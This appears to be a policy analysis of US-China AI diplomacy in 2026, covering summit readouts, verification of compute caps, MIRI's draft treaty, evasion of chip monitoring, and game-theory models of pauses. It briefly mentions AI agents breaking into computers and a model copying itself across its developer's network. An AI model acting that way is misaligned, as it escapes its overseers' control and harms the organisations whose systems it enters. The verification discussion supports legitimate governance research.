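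China's readout of Xi's meeting with Trump mentions AI explicitly but briefly. In the Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), written for the state news agency Xinhua, Xi calls for both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump lists super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. The readout covers Taiwan, trade, drugs, migrants and telephone fraud, but not surveillance, human rights or the military use of AI.

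Bessent nonetheless emphasised the military use of AI the next day. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, and that competition between the two countries would not affect this. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

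If Bessent's account is right, the understanding goes well beyond Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. A promise never to launch a major operation without a human decision would have the content of a ban (level 3). But Bessent referred both to "any military decisions", which could include a drone choosing a target, and to "major military actions", which might not. Being "involved" could mean deciding, or merely pressing a button to approve what a machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, warned in the same VOA article that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendation unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

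China has not contradicted Bessent's account in its readout, but Xi's sentence about human control is too general to confirm it. Without a text, neither side can hold the other to a particular version. The understanding is therefore a weak level 1, because there is not even a shared statement.

That same week Trump said at APEC that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He also called it "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed care. His opposition to regulation is compatible with an agreement between presidents if such an agreement does not count as regulation. It would be hard to reconcile with a broader treaty that included inspectors, and that conflict has nothing to do with China's human-rights record.

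The public dispute over technology that week was about chips. Three days before the meeting, the US tightened its rules on renting advanced chips remotely, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

### Surveillance in texts outside the bilateral talks

The 2021 UNESCO recommendation remains the best example of a text that explicitly opposes mass surveillance. China was among the countries that adopted it, at a time when the United States was not a UNESCO member. The United States rejoined in 2023, but the Trump administration later decided to leave again, with effect from the end of December 2026.

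The two governments have also both supported a UN resolution that covers AI and human rights. The United States drafted the resolution, on safe and trustworthy AI, and China co-sponsored it. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote in March 2024. It calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. The United States then co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries to develop AI. A critic of China's policies in Xinjiang could argue that the surveillance system there is exactly the kind of system the first resolution calls on states to stop using. Beijing could accept that resolution because it leaves each government to judge its own systems, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

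Even wording on human rights has not stopped the two governments from agreeing to shared statements. A binding rule would be a harder test, and they have never attempted one.

### What else could explain the silence

The simplest reading is that the two governments left surveillance off the agenda in 2026, still reached only levels 1 and 2, and so must have been held back by something else. They had in effect already separated surveillance from catastrophic risk, yet they agreed to neither a ban nor verified limits. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that a surveillance clause is preventing a stronger agreement.

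It is weaker evidence about what the presidents said in private. Trump told reporters in September that he and Xi had discussed Taiwan, but Taiwan is not among the eight items on the Chinese list. Bessent considered the Shenzhen understanding one of the trip's main achievements, yet neither government wrote it down. An awkward exchange about Xinjiang could also have gone unrecorded.

Surveillance may also have shaped the talks before they began. After the May summit, the White House said in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that the relationship should rest on "fairness and reciprocity". By September both governments had added "respect" before those words. IBC World News' *Xi-Trump agree on constructive China-US relations* reports that the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said afterwards that respect included recognising each other's social systems and development paths.

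Washington has not endorsed Wang's definition, and "respect" is a common word in diplomacy. But on his reading, Washington agreed to terms for the talks that any American proposal about surveillance would breach, and the dispute could return as soon as an American president raised the subject. Still, Washington appears to have conceded little by accepting one vague word, and the dialogue went ahead.

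The results under Biden and Trump are weak evidence that dropping human rights helped. Biden criticised China over Xinjiang and reached level 1, while the governments reached level 2 under Trump, when the public accounts did not mention human rights. But Biden obtained a promise of talks on the same day he raised Xinjiang. By September 2026, both governments also had a new reason to want an incident channel, because AI agents had begun breaking into other organisations' computers. The comparison cannot separate the effect of this new reason from the effect of dropping human rights. The difference is also small, since level 2 is only one level higher and includes no duty to notify.

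The talks have also had little time. Only two months passed between the first round of the AI dialogue and the Shenzhen meeting, while the United States and the Soviet Union needed two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972, to negotiate their first limits on nuclear arms. The talks may not have moved from an incident channel to verified limits partly because nobody has done the work yet. But Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, argued in the VOA article on the incident channel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship can support, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe that it can catch up.

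## Could either side check that the other was keeping its promises?

The answer depends on what they have promised. A shared statement (level 1) leaves nothing to check. If the two governments agreed to cap AI training, each could start inspecting the other's largest data centres almost immediately, provided the other let its inspectors in. Neither could yet rule out a small secret project, and the methods most likely to find one would also reveal the most about the country being inspected.

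### What each promise leaves to check

With an incident channel (level 2), each government would want to know whether the other had failed to report an incident. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign company's computers leaves traces there, so the victim may find out without an official report. But a model that copies itself onto other machines inside its developer's network leaves no trace abroad, so the rival government would learn of it only if the developer's government reported it.

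How hard a ban (level 3) is to check depends on what it forbids. To confirm that no computer can launch a nuclear missile, inspectors would have to examine the command system, which no nuclear power would show to a rival. A rule requiring companies to test their strongest models for dangerous knowledge before release would be easier to check, because inspectors could repeat the tests.

Verified limits (level 4) need the most checking. A company trains a leading model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. To check a cap on training, a government would have to know where the other country's chips are and what they are computing. It would also have to monitor research, since a better training method can produce an equally capable model with fewer chips.

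*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at the American think tank RAND, divides verification into four checks. Two test whether a company or government did the computing it declared and whether that computing obeyed the rules. The other two test whether its declared data centres did any other computing and whether it has data centres it never declared. Cheats would choose whichever check they thought easiest to evade, so a system that performed three of them perfectly could still fail because of a weak fourth.

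### Six ways to watch a data centre

Baker and colleagues then describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle carry out all four checks on its own. The first uses features inside the AI chip. With "secure boot", a chip runs only approved system software, which could then keep a signed log of what the chip computes. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties combine secret information inside a chip without showing it to each other. A company could supply an encrypted model and an inspector an encrypted test, and the chip would output only the result, which might be a single pass or fail.

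Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried some of them in a pilot project with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues think skilled attackers could probably break the current versions. Each government would also have to trust a feature designed by a company from the other country, such as Nvidia or Huawei.

The next two layers use separate devices, which inspectors could fit to many chips already in use. Network taps would intercept the data that passes between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with what the owner says the chips are doing. Sensors would record physical measurements such as power consumption. Inspectors would then repeat a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, check that the results match, and calculate whether the declared jobs account for all the computing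 that the measurements imply. Engineers still have to develop suitable taps and sensors, tamper-proof cases for the servers, and the trusted computers. They also need tests that can catch an owner who designs fake jobs to pass when inspectors repeat only a sample.

The last three layers of verification rely on people. Governments could protect and reward whistleblowers, interview staff at AI companies and data centres, and use their own intelligence agencies. They already know how to do all this and would need little new technology. But nobody knows how well it would work against a determined state, which could limit a secret project to a few people chosen for their loyalty.

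So the layers that are ready are the ones whose reliability is hardest to judge. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, so they still conclude that states could eventually be confident of catching violations. But a plausible answer is some way from a device that has survived attacks by Chinese or American intelligence, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the chip and device layers until engineers have made substantial progress.

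### How long the missing parts would take

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated which verification measures could start immediately. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. MIRI's researchers would like verification to be feasible, which is a reason to read their estimates with some care.

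By their account, physical inspections need no new technology. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. A remote alternative would have each chip answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its replies would show roughly where it was. That requires better protection for the secret digital key that the chip uses to prove its identity, because anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

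Scher and Thiergart also favour limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while a chip running a finished model sends out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. The group could still serve customers, but it would be of little use in a big training run. This probably needs only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to read any of the company's code.

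A more sophisticated option is a secure processor that sits next to each AI chip, checks what the chip is doing, and destroys it if someone tampers with the casing. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. They expected most of the other methods in their report to need years of research.

A 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that it would take two to five years to develop monitoring features inside chips that were secure enough to deter a capable state afraid of being caught. Less secure versions might take only months. In November 2025, MIRI researchers wrote that they knew of no significant progress since that study and that two to five more years seemed the right estimate. They estimated that modifying existing chips would then take another one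 or two years. On these estimates, even if both governments had started work that month, they could not have replaced inspectors with remote monitoring before about the end of 2028.

These timelines matter less if inspectors can go in person. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often make up for missing technology. The two governments could therefore begin checking large data centres now if each gave the other permission.

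### The MIRI draft treaty

The most detailed plan for using all this is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also a MIRI project. It includes the full text of a possible 15-article treaty, led by the United States and China and open to every other country. The treaty is meant to stop the development of superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

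The draft measures training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one step of arithmetic. It sets three main thresholds:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data in advance, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.
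- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal. For further training of models that already exist, the limit is ten times lower, at 10²³.

These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the cap, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the cap. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system and training methods keep improving.

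To enforce the thresholds, the draft would require every owner of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, a top-end Nvidia chip introduced in 2022, to put them in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Inspectors would monitor these facilities continuously, follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and require owners to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

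Parties could also ask for up to 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country, which would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But each inspection needs the consent of every member of the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a state cannot refuse a surprise inspection, although no state has ever requested one. The other side would probably treat a veto as a sign of guilt, but it would have to act on suspicion alone.

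Under the draft treaty, countries would first respond to a proven violation with sanctions and appeals to the UN Security Council. They could then sabotage the illegal project through cyberattacks or, as a last resort, destroy its hardware by military force. The treaty would forbid retaliation against such an attack if the attack met the treaty's conditions. It is hard to imagine the United States or China, both nuclear powers, accepting such an attack on its own territory.

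Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They also list its drawbacks: the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, industry would lose money, and governments could misuse their new powers. Taiwan is another problem because TSMC, a company there, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, so inspectors would have to work on an island that Beijing claims as its own. The draft by Scher and colleagues suggests copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the nuclear treaty.

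### How large would a secret site have to be?

A cheat with one H100 chip would need about 32 years to reach the draft's cap of 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low numerical precision that suits AI training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume that half of this capacity does useful work, which leaves about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, reaching the cap would take about a billion seconds, or some 11,700 days.

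Adding chips shortens the time proportionally if the chips work together efficiently. The last column shows how long after the treaty takes effect the authorities are expected to have registered all clusters of each size, according to the draft.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach the 10²⁴ cap | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
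| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each registration deadline falls just before a cluster of that size could exceed the cap, except for the largest clusters, which could exceed it on the first afternoon. If the authorities took a month instead of ten days to register clusters of 1,000 chips, an owner could exceed the cap twice in the meantime.

A cheat would need about 1,000 chips for 12 days, or about 100 chips for four months. At 2025 prices, 100 H100s cost around $3 million. They draw 70 kilowatts, not counting cooling and other equipment, and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Scher and colleagues think satellites and electricity data would reveal sites with 10,000 chips or more. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Sales records would help, but they also estimate that smugglers have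 already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A secret site with 1,000 chips would need at most 1 per cent of that supply.

This is a smaller problem for the treaty than it sounds, because the violations that are hardest to detect are also the least useful, at least with the training methods of 2025. The cap is so low that a secret run just over it, at 10²⁴ FLOP, would produce a model weaker than many that anyone can already download. Catching up with the strongest models would take far more compute. California's 2025 AI safety law reserves the term "frontier model" for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap. A run of that size would take more than three years on 1,000 chips, or about four months on 10,000. Intelligence services can probably find a site with 10,000 chips, according to Scher and colleagues.

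This reassurance has gaps. A state could split a large training run among several smaller sites, and Scher and Thiergart regard advances in such distributed training as one of the main difficulties for verification. A cheat could also start from a powerful model that its developer has published. The draft limits further training of such models to 10²³ FLOP, but it also lets anyone keep 16 chips without monitoring, and 16 chips could exceed that limit in 73 days.

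The third gap grows with time. According to a 2024 study cited in the draft, each year better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount. If that continued for three years, 16 chips could produce the equivalent of today's 10²⁴ model in less than a month. The cap would then have to keep falling until it covered ordinary consumer computers, unless the treaty also stopped people from finding better methods.

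### Why a rival might refuse to be inspected

Even a reliable inspection system may be unacceptable to the state it inspects. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman made this argument about weapons in general in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Arms races are expensive, so rivals ought to save money by agreeing on the same balance of forces at a lower level, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman argue that each side needs to see enough of the other's forces to confirm that the other is complying, but that information could also help it attack or overtake the other. An agreement is possible only if some degree of openness satisfies the inspector without endangering the inspected state. They tested the theory on the great powers between the world wars, the superpowers in the Cold War, and Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991.

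UN inspections in Iraq show how verification can raise fears of spying. The inspectors had a mandate to find Iraq's banned weapons, but Baghdad accused them of spying for its enemies. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Iraq had many other reasons to obstruct the inspectors, but its fear of spying had some basis.

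For AI data centres, the strength of the objection depends on what the inspectors learn. The location of a large data centre is hardly a secret, because its buildings and power lines are visible from space. Baker and colleagues point out that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though that information was useful for targeting. Disclosing locations could be riskier under an AI treaty, however. The MIRI draft would gather chips into fewer places, partly to make them easier to disable, and would authorise attacks on violators. A Chinese general might therefore see a complete list of China's AI sites as a list of targets.

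What happens inside a data centre is far more sensitive. Unlike a missile, a trained model can be stolen by copying a file of numbers, called weights. The same centre may also hold customers' private data or run software for the armed forces. The MIRI draft would require developers to give inspectors supervised access to all the code and data for any run above 10²² FLOP. This would reveal less than it first appears, because the code would be allowed to use only methods from a list that both sides had already approved. The draft allows less intrusive checks at military sites, which would protect their secrets but also make them an obvious place to cheat.

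Confidential Computing and the trusted computers described by Baker and colleagues are meant to address this trade-off. If an inspector's test could return only a pass or fail, the inspected state would reveal almost nothing. Coe and Vaynman think better monitoring technology could make new arms control agreements possible. For now, though, the technology is not secure enough for either government to rely on it against the other. Coe and Vaynman's argument therefore gives a strong reason to expect resistance to inspections of how chips are used, but a much weaker reason to expect resistance to counting chips at sites that satellites can already see.

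The trade-off also has nothing to do with how either state treats its own citizens. The US government would not want Chinese inspectors in a data centre that serves the Pentagon even if China did not surveil people in Xinjiang.

### Watching the researchers

A ban on research is the hardest kind of limit to check, because an improvement in AI training may exist only as an idea and a few pages of code, whereas nuclear inspectors can look for uranium. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) takes up this problem, which the draft treaty left partly open, and lists 28 measures that governments might use. Scher is also one of the draft's main authors.

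Scher cites a finding by his MIRI colleague Peter Barnett that researchers developed around half of the innovations behind the models DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. That is less than half of what the draft treaty would let anyone own without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Scher sees two things that would help inspectors. First, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to test them. Inspectors could review the code on the big clusters for techniques that nobody had declared or published, which would suggest forbidden research elsewhere. Second, few people can advance the field, probably tens of thousands, and most would obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban with criminal penalties would cut total research effort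 to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative.

The second advantage may not last, because AI companies are trying to automate their own research. Scher expects that by the time any agreement took effect, AI systems would be doing a substantial share of the work, and perhaps all of it. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but hardly any human experts, so fewer people could reveal it. He concludes that undeclared data centres are the most difficult challenge, especially if AI systems become good at research before governments reach an agreement. Inspectors would also have to watch what people used existing models for, which requires much closer monitoring than enforcing a limit on training. The one benefit he mentions is that people would object less to intensive monitoring of AI systems than of scientists.

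To find secret projects, Scher would rely most on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. He suggests financial rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For companies that declare themselves, he prefers automated tools that read their code and alert a person only when something looks wrong. Whistleblower schemes and interviews could start soon, but monitoring chips would need a lot of development first.

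Several of Scher's other measures amount to close surveillance of individuals. Governments could put monitoring software on researchers' work computers, make them work in secure rooms without their phones, send undercover agents to offer them illegal jobs, and give them lie detector tests, which he admits are unreliable. The draft treaty would also have officials track where former AI researchers work. Scher warns that, without adequate safeguards, governments could misuse such powers for political repression and "surveillance overreach", and Baker and colleagues give a similar warning about verification in general.

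This brings surveillance back into the negotiations, because Washington would be asking Beijing to watch thousands of Chinese scientists more closely, even though there would be no reason to suspect most of them. If the treaty also banned mass surveillance, it would need a carefully worded exception for this monitoring, and each government could then try to widen that exception. The same obligations would apply in the United States, where researchers might find Chinese auditors in their offices and would surely go to court. The US government has claimed since 1946 that nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

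Protecting whistleblowers could cause more trouble than monitoring. The draft would oblige each country to offer asylum to people who reported violations, and to their families. By signing, Beijing would agree to let its scientists take their knowledge to America under the treaty's protection.

Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. They argue that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people could end up with unrivalled power, whereas a treaty would give societies time to prepare. The argument is reasonable for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it will not persuade those who doubt that it is coming, who would see only the new police powers. This kind of dispute would arise only over a ban on research, because counting chips and inspecting data centres would not require anyone to watch individual scientists.

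### Checking less

Governments can make an agreement that covers only what they can verify. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which they could not reliably detect from a distance. The ban covered less than its supporters had wanted, but each side could monitor it without sending inspectors to the other's territory.

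A narrow AI ban could work in a similar way. Baker and colleagues note that governments can skip or simplify some of the four checks if the promise is modest enough. For example, a rule that companies must test whether each new model helps people make biological weapons before releasing it doesn't require anyone to find secret data centres. Inspectors need to know that the model they test is the one the company releases, and that the test reliably detects danger. Where a company publishes its weights, as DeepSeek does, a foreign government can download the model and test it. For other models, confidential computing could show that the tested and released versions match, though Scher and Thiergart doubted that current chips would withstand interference by a powerful state. They also warned that the science of testing was still at an early stage, so a dangerous model could pass.

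Such a rule would miss models that a government or company used only in secret, but that gap is tolerable for some purposes. For example, requiring DNA companies to screen their orders would protect both countries from terrorists even if their armies ignored the rule. Either side could check compliance by placing test orders for dangerous sequences. Neither government would have much reason to cheat, so occasional checks would probably be enough.

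The MIRI proposal would build up to its treaty in stages. The first would be a joint declaration against certain uses of AI, including a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The second would add secure communication channels, confidential annual disclosures about the most consequential AI systems, and advance notice of major training runs. Only then would the two governments negotiate a cap and test the inspections together. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 covers part of the second stage, but not the disclosures or the advance notice.

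Partial checking is much less convincing for a cap on training. The more a side could gain by cheating, the better the checks must be, and a government that believes a lead in AI would be decisive may not accept even a small chance that its rival has a hidden site. It could accept the same chance in a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, because an undetected breach probably wouldn't change the balance of power. Verification is therefore a serious obstacle to level 4 and to any ban on research, but it does not explain why the two governments have not agreed on narrower bans at level 3.

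## Would either side gain by refusing or breaking a pause?

Whether a government wants a pause in AI development depends on what it expects from a race. If it thinks it would win and the danger is small, it gains by refusing. If it thinks a race would probably end in disaster even for the winner, it gains by signing, and would then break the agreement only if it could get well ahead before the other side reacted. The other side has less time to react as a pause goes on, because both countries keep adding computing power, so a pause that suits both governments in its first year may not suit them by its third.

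### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a payoff table from game theory to set out the case for racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least matches the most capable people at every mental task. In the version below, the first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one. The numbers show only how each side ranks the outcomes.

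| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China pauses, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better whatever China does, and China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 instead of the 3 each would get if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to pause would not help because each side would gain by breaking it.

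Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong and change three of them. They lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1, because haste makes catastrophe more likely, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because a lead might not bring domination. They raise the payoff for a mutual pause to 5, because working together on safety would have its own benefits.

| | China pauses | China races |
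|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each country does best by pausing if the other pauses, and by racing if the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Both countries are best off if both pause, but either will still race if it doubts that the other will pause.

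Greater fear of catastrophe does not by itself turn the first game into the second. If the payoff from a mutual race falls to 1 and nothing else changes, each side still does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing alone is worth 4 and pausing together 3, while racing together is worth 1 and pausing alone 0. The dilemma disappears only if racing alone is worth less than pausing together, which means a government must believe that a country could bring disaster on itself even if its rival paused. A government that thinks only frantic competition is dangerous, and that a single careful leader would be safe, still faces a prisoner's dilemma.

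Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to think the winner of an AI race would be in danger. Besides the risks of loss of control and misuse, a rival that feared domination might start a war to prevent it. Repeated shocks might break down institutions, or people might gradually hand power to AI because their competitors were doing so. Most of these dangers would remain even if AI did what its developers intended. Racing would also make safety research less useful, because a test showing that a system is dangerous helps only if the developer can then stop.

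These are good reasons to lower the payoff from racing alone, but they do not show how far to lower it. Raising the payoff for a mutual pause from 3 to 5 is also a judgement, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list the benefits that would justify it but do not measure them.

### How likely victory would have to be

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the last volume of a report on tamper-resistant hardware that could enforce rules on AI chips, put the choice into a formula. They set the value of an agreement that both sides keep at 1. Losing a race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. A country gains by secretly breaking the agreement if

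value of winning × chance that the race avoids catastrophe × its own chance of winning > 1.

Suppose winning a race is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement, and the race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. A country then gains by breaking the agreement only if its chance of winning is more than about 74 per cent, since 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9) is about 0.74. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement and the risk is 5 per cent, a 53 per cent chance is enough.

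When the risk is high enough, even a country that is certain to win does not gain by cheating. If winning is worth 1.5, the threshold is a risk of one in three. Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1 divided by the value of winning, but their own inequality gives 1 minus that figure.

They base the 10 per cent partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5 per cent or more. They argue that the risk would be higher without international coordination. The value of winning is much harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it.

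Quick detection makes cheating less attractive, because the two sides would start racing from almost equal positions and the cheat's chance of winning would be close to 50 per cent. If an agreement relies on inspection, both countries still own large numbers of unrestricted chips, so a collapse could set off a sudden and dangerous race. Hardware that blocks forbidden training would avoid this, but governments might hesitate to accept it because a country that found a way round it could build up a big lead while its rival's chips were still locked.

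### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes step by step how the two governments might agree on a pause. The project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. Gan (2026) summarises the terms in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, companies train models only in data centres that inspectors audit.

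In this scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the agreement. Even during the slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the notes to a podcast interview with Kokotajlo.

The AI Futures Project thinks a secret programme would have less than a 10 per cent chance of success, because it would need to stay hidden and also progress quickly. A reader commented on the project's blog that China might sign anyway and run a secret programme, because slowing America down would be a gain even if the programme failed. But the inspectors would also slow China's own large projects, so China would gain only if it lost less from the pause than America did. Still, a low chance of secret success is not enough to prove that a government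 would join in good faith.

### Why time runs out during a pause

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asked how long an agreement like Plan A could keep both countries willing to comply. Gan's model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the gap each month and accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

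If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it slows down as it approaches. With research at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + u) ÷ δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If diffusion supplies about four-fifths of the follower's progress, catching up takes roughly twice as long as the original lead. In Gan's main example, a six-month lead gives the leader 12 months before the follower draws level.

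The leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year without losing its lead. In Gan's simulations this cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 per cent to 29 per cent, compared with 27 per cent if both countries pause for a year. A mutual pause could last longer, and a two-year one would cut the risk to 7 per cent. That figure applies only if the first country to finish developing top-level AI also ends the danger from the other's programme. If the other programme continues, the risk after the same pause is 79 per cent.

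During a mutual pause the gap between the two countries' best models stays the same, but their data centres keep growing. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and research capacity every year. A secret programme that begins two years into the pause starts from the same model as one that begins on the first day, but with four times the research capacity, and would catch up in under six months.

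The leader needs to discover the breach and restart its own development before the other side catches up. The time it has to discover the breach, which Gan calls the response window, is the catch-up time minus the time needed to restart. In the main example restarting takes no time, so the window is 12 months at the start.

Monitoring has to catch cheating within that window often enough that a country expects to do better by complying. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both race. A country that waits while the other advances gets 0.6. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If the other side catches the cheating in time, both countries race. If the chance of that is 32 per cent, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying.

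With a 12-month window, inspectors could have a 32 per cent chance of detecting a violation even if they would need 31 months on average to find one. If the window is shorter, they have to work faster to keep the same chance, which costs more. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains by avoiding a race, and that gain is 1.5 in this example.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Average time inspectors may take to find a violation | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs (a race pays 1.00) |
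|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

In month 18.9, the window reaches 6.9 months, and the monitoring costs exactly as much as the pause is worth. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

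Gan then changed the assumptions one at a time:

| Change | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

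Shared safety research makes the pause safer, so both countries have more to lose by ending it. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds for almost all of the planned 36 months. After month 31.8, a country that cheated could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart.

A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, even though it starts six months behind. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at the original cost. If monitoring cost half as much, the two could at least begin a pause.

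### How much the dates are worth

These dates are not forecasts. Gan calls the inputs illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The lead and the catch-up time come from judgements by the AI Futures Project. In the main example, development freezes once AI can automate machine-learning engineering, which is earlier than under Plan A, and the freeze lasts three years instead of five. The example therefore does not show that Plan A would collapse within two years.

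The mechanism is more convincing than the dates. A secret programme becomes faster during a pause as long as computing power keeps growing and the follower does some research of its own. A treaty that also stopped the growth of computing power would remove this effect but give up much of the economic growth that is supposed to make Plan A attractive.

Some governments would find even the early months unacceptable. The 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated would still go undetected 68 per cent of the time. Better odds would require much more monitoring.

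However, Gan may exaggerate what a cheat would gain. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader. But if the leader restarted after the full 36 months, it would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Overtaking a paused rival is therefore worth the risk only if the cheat can use a temporary lead to do something decisive.

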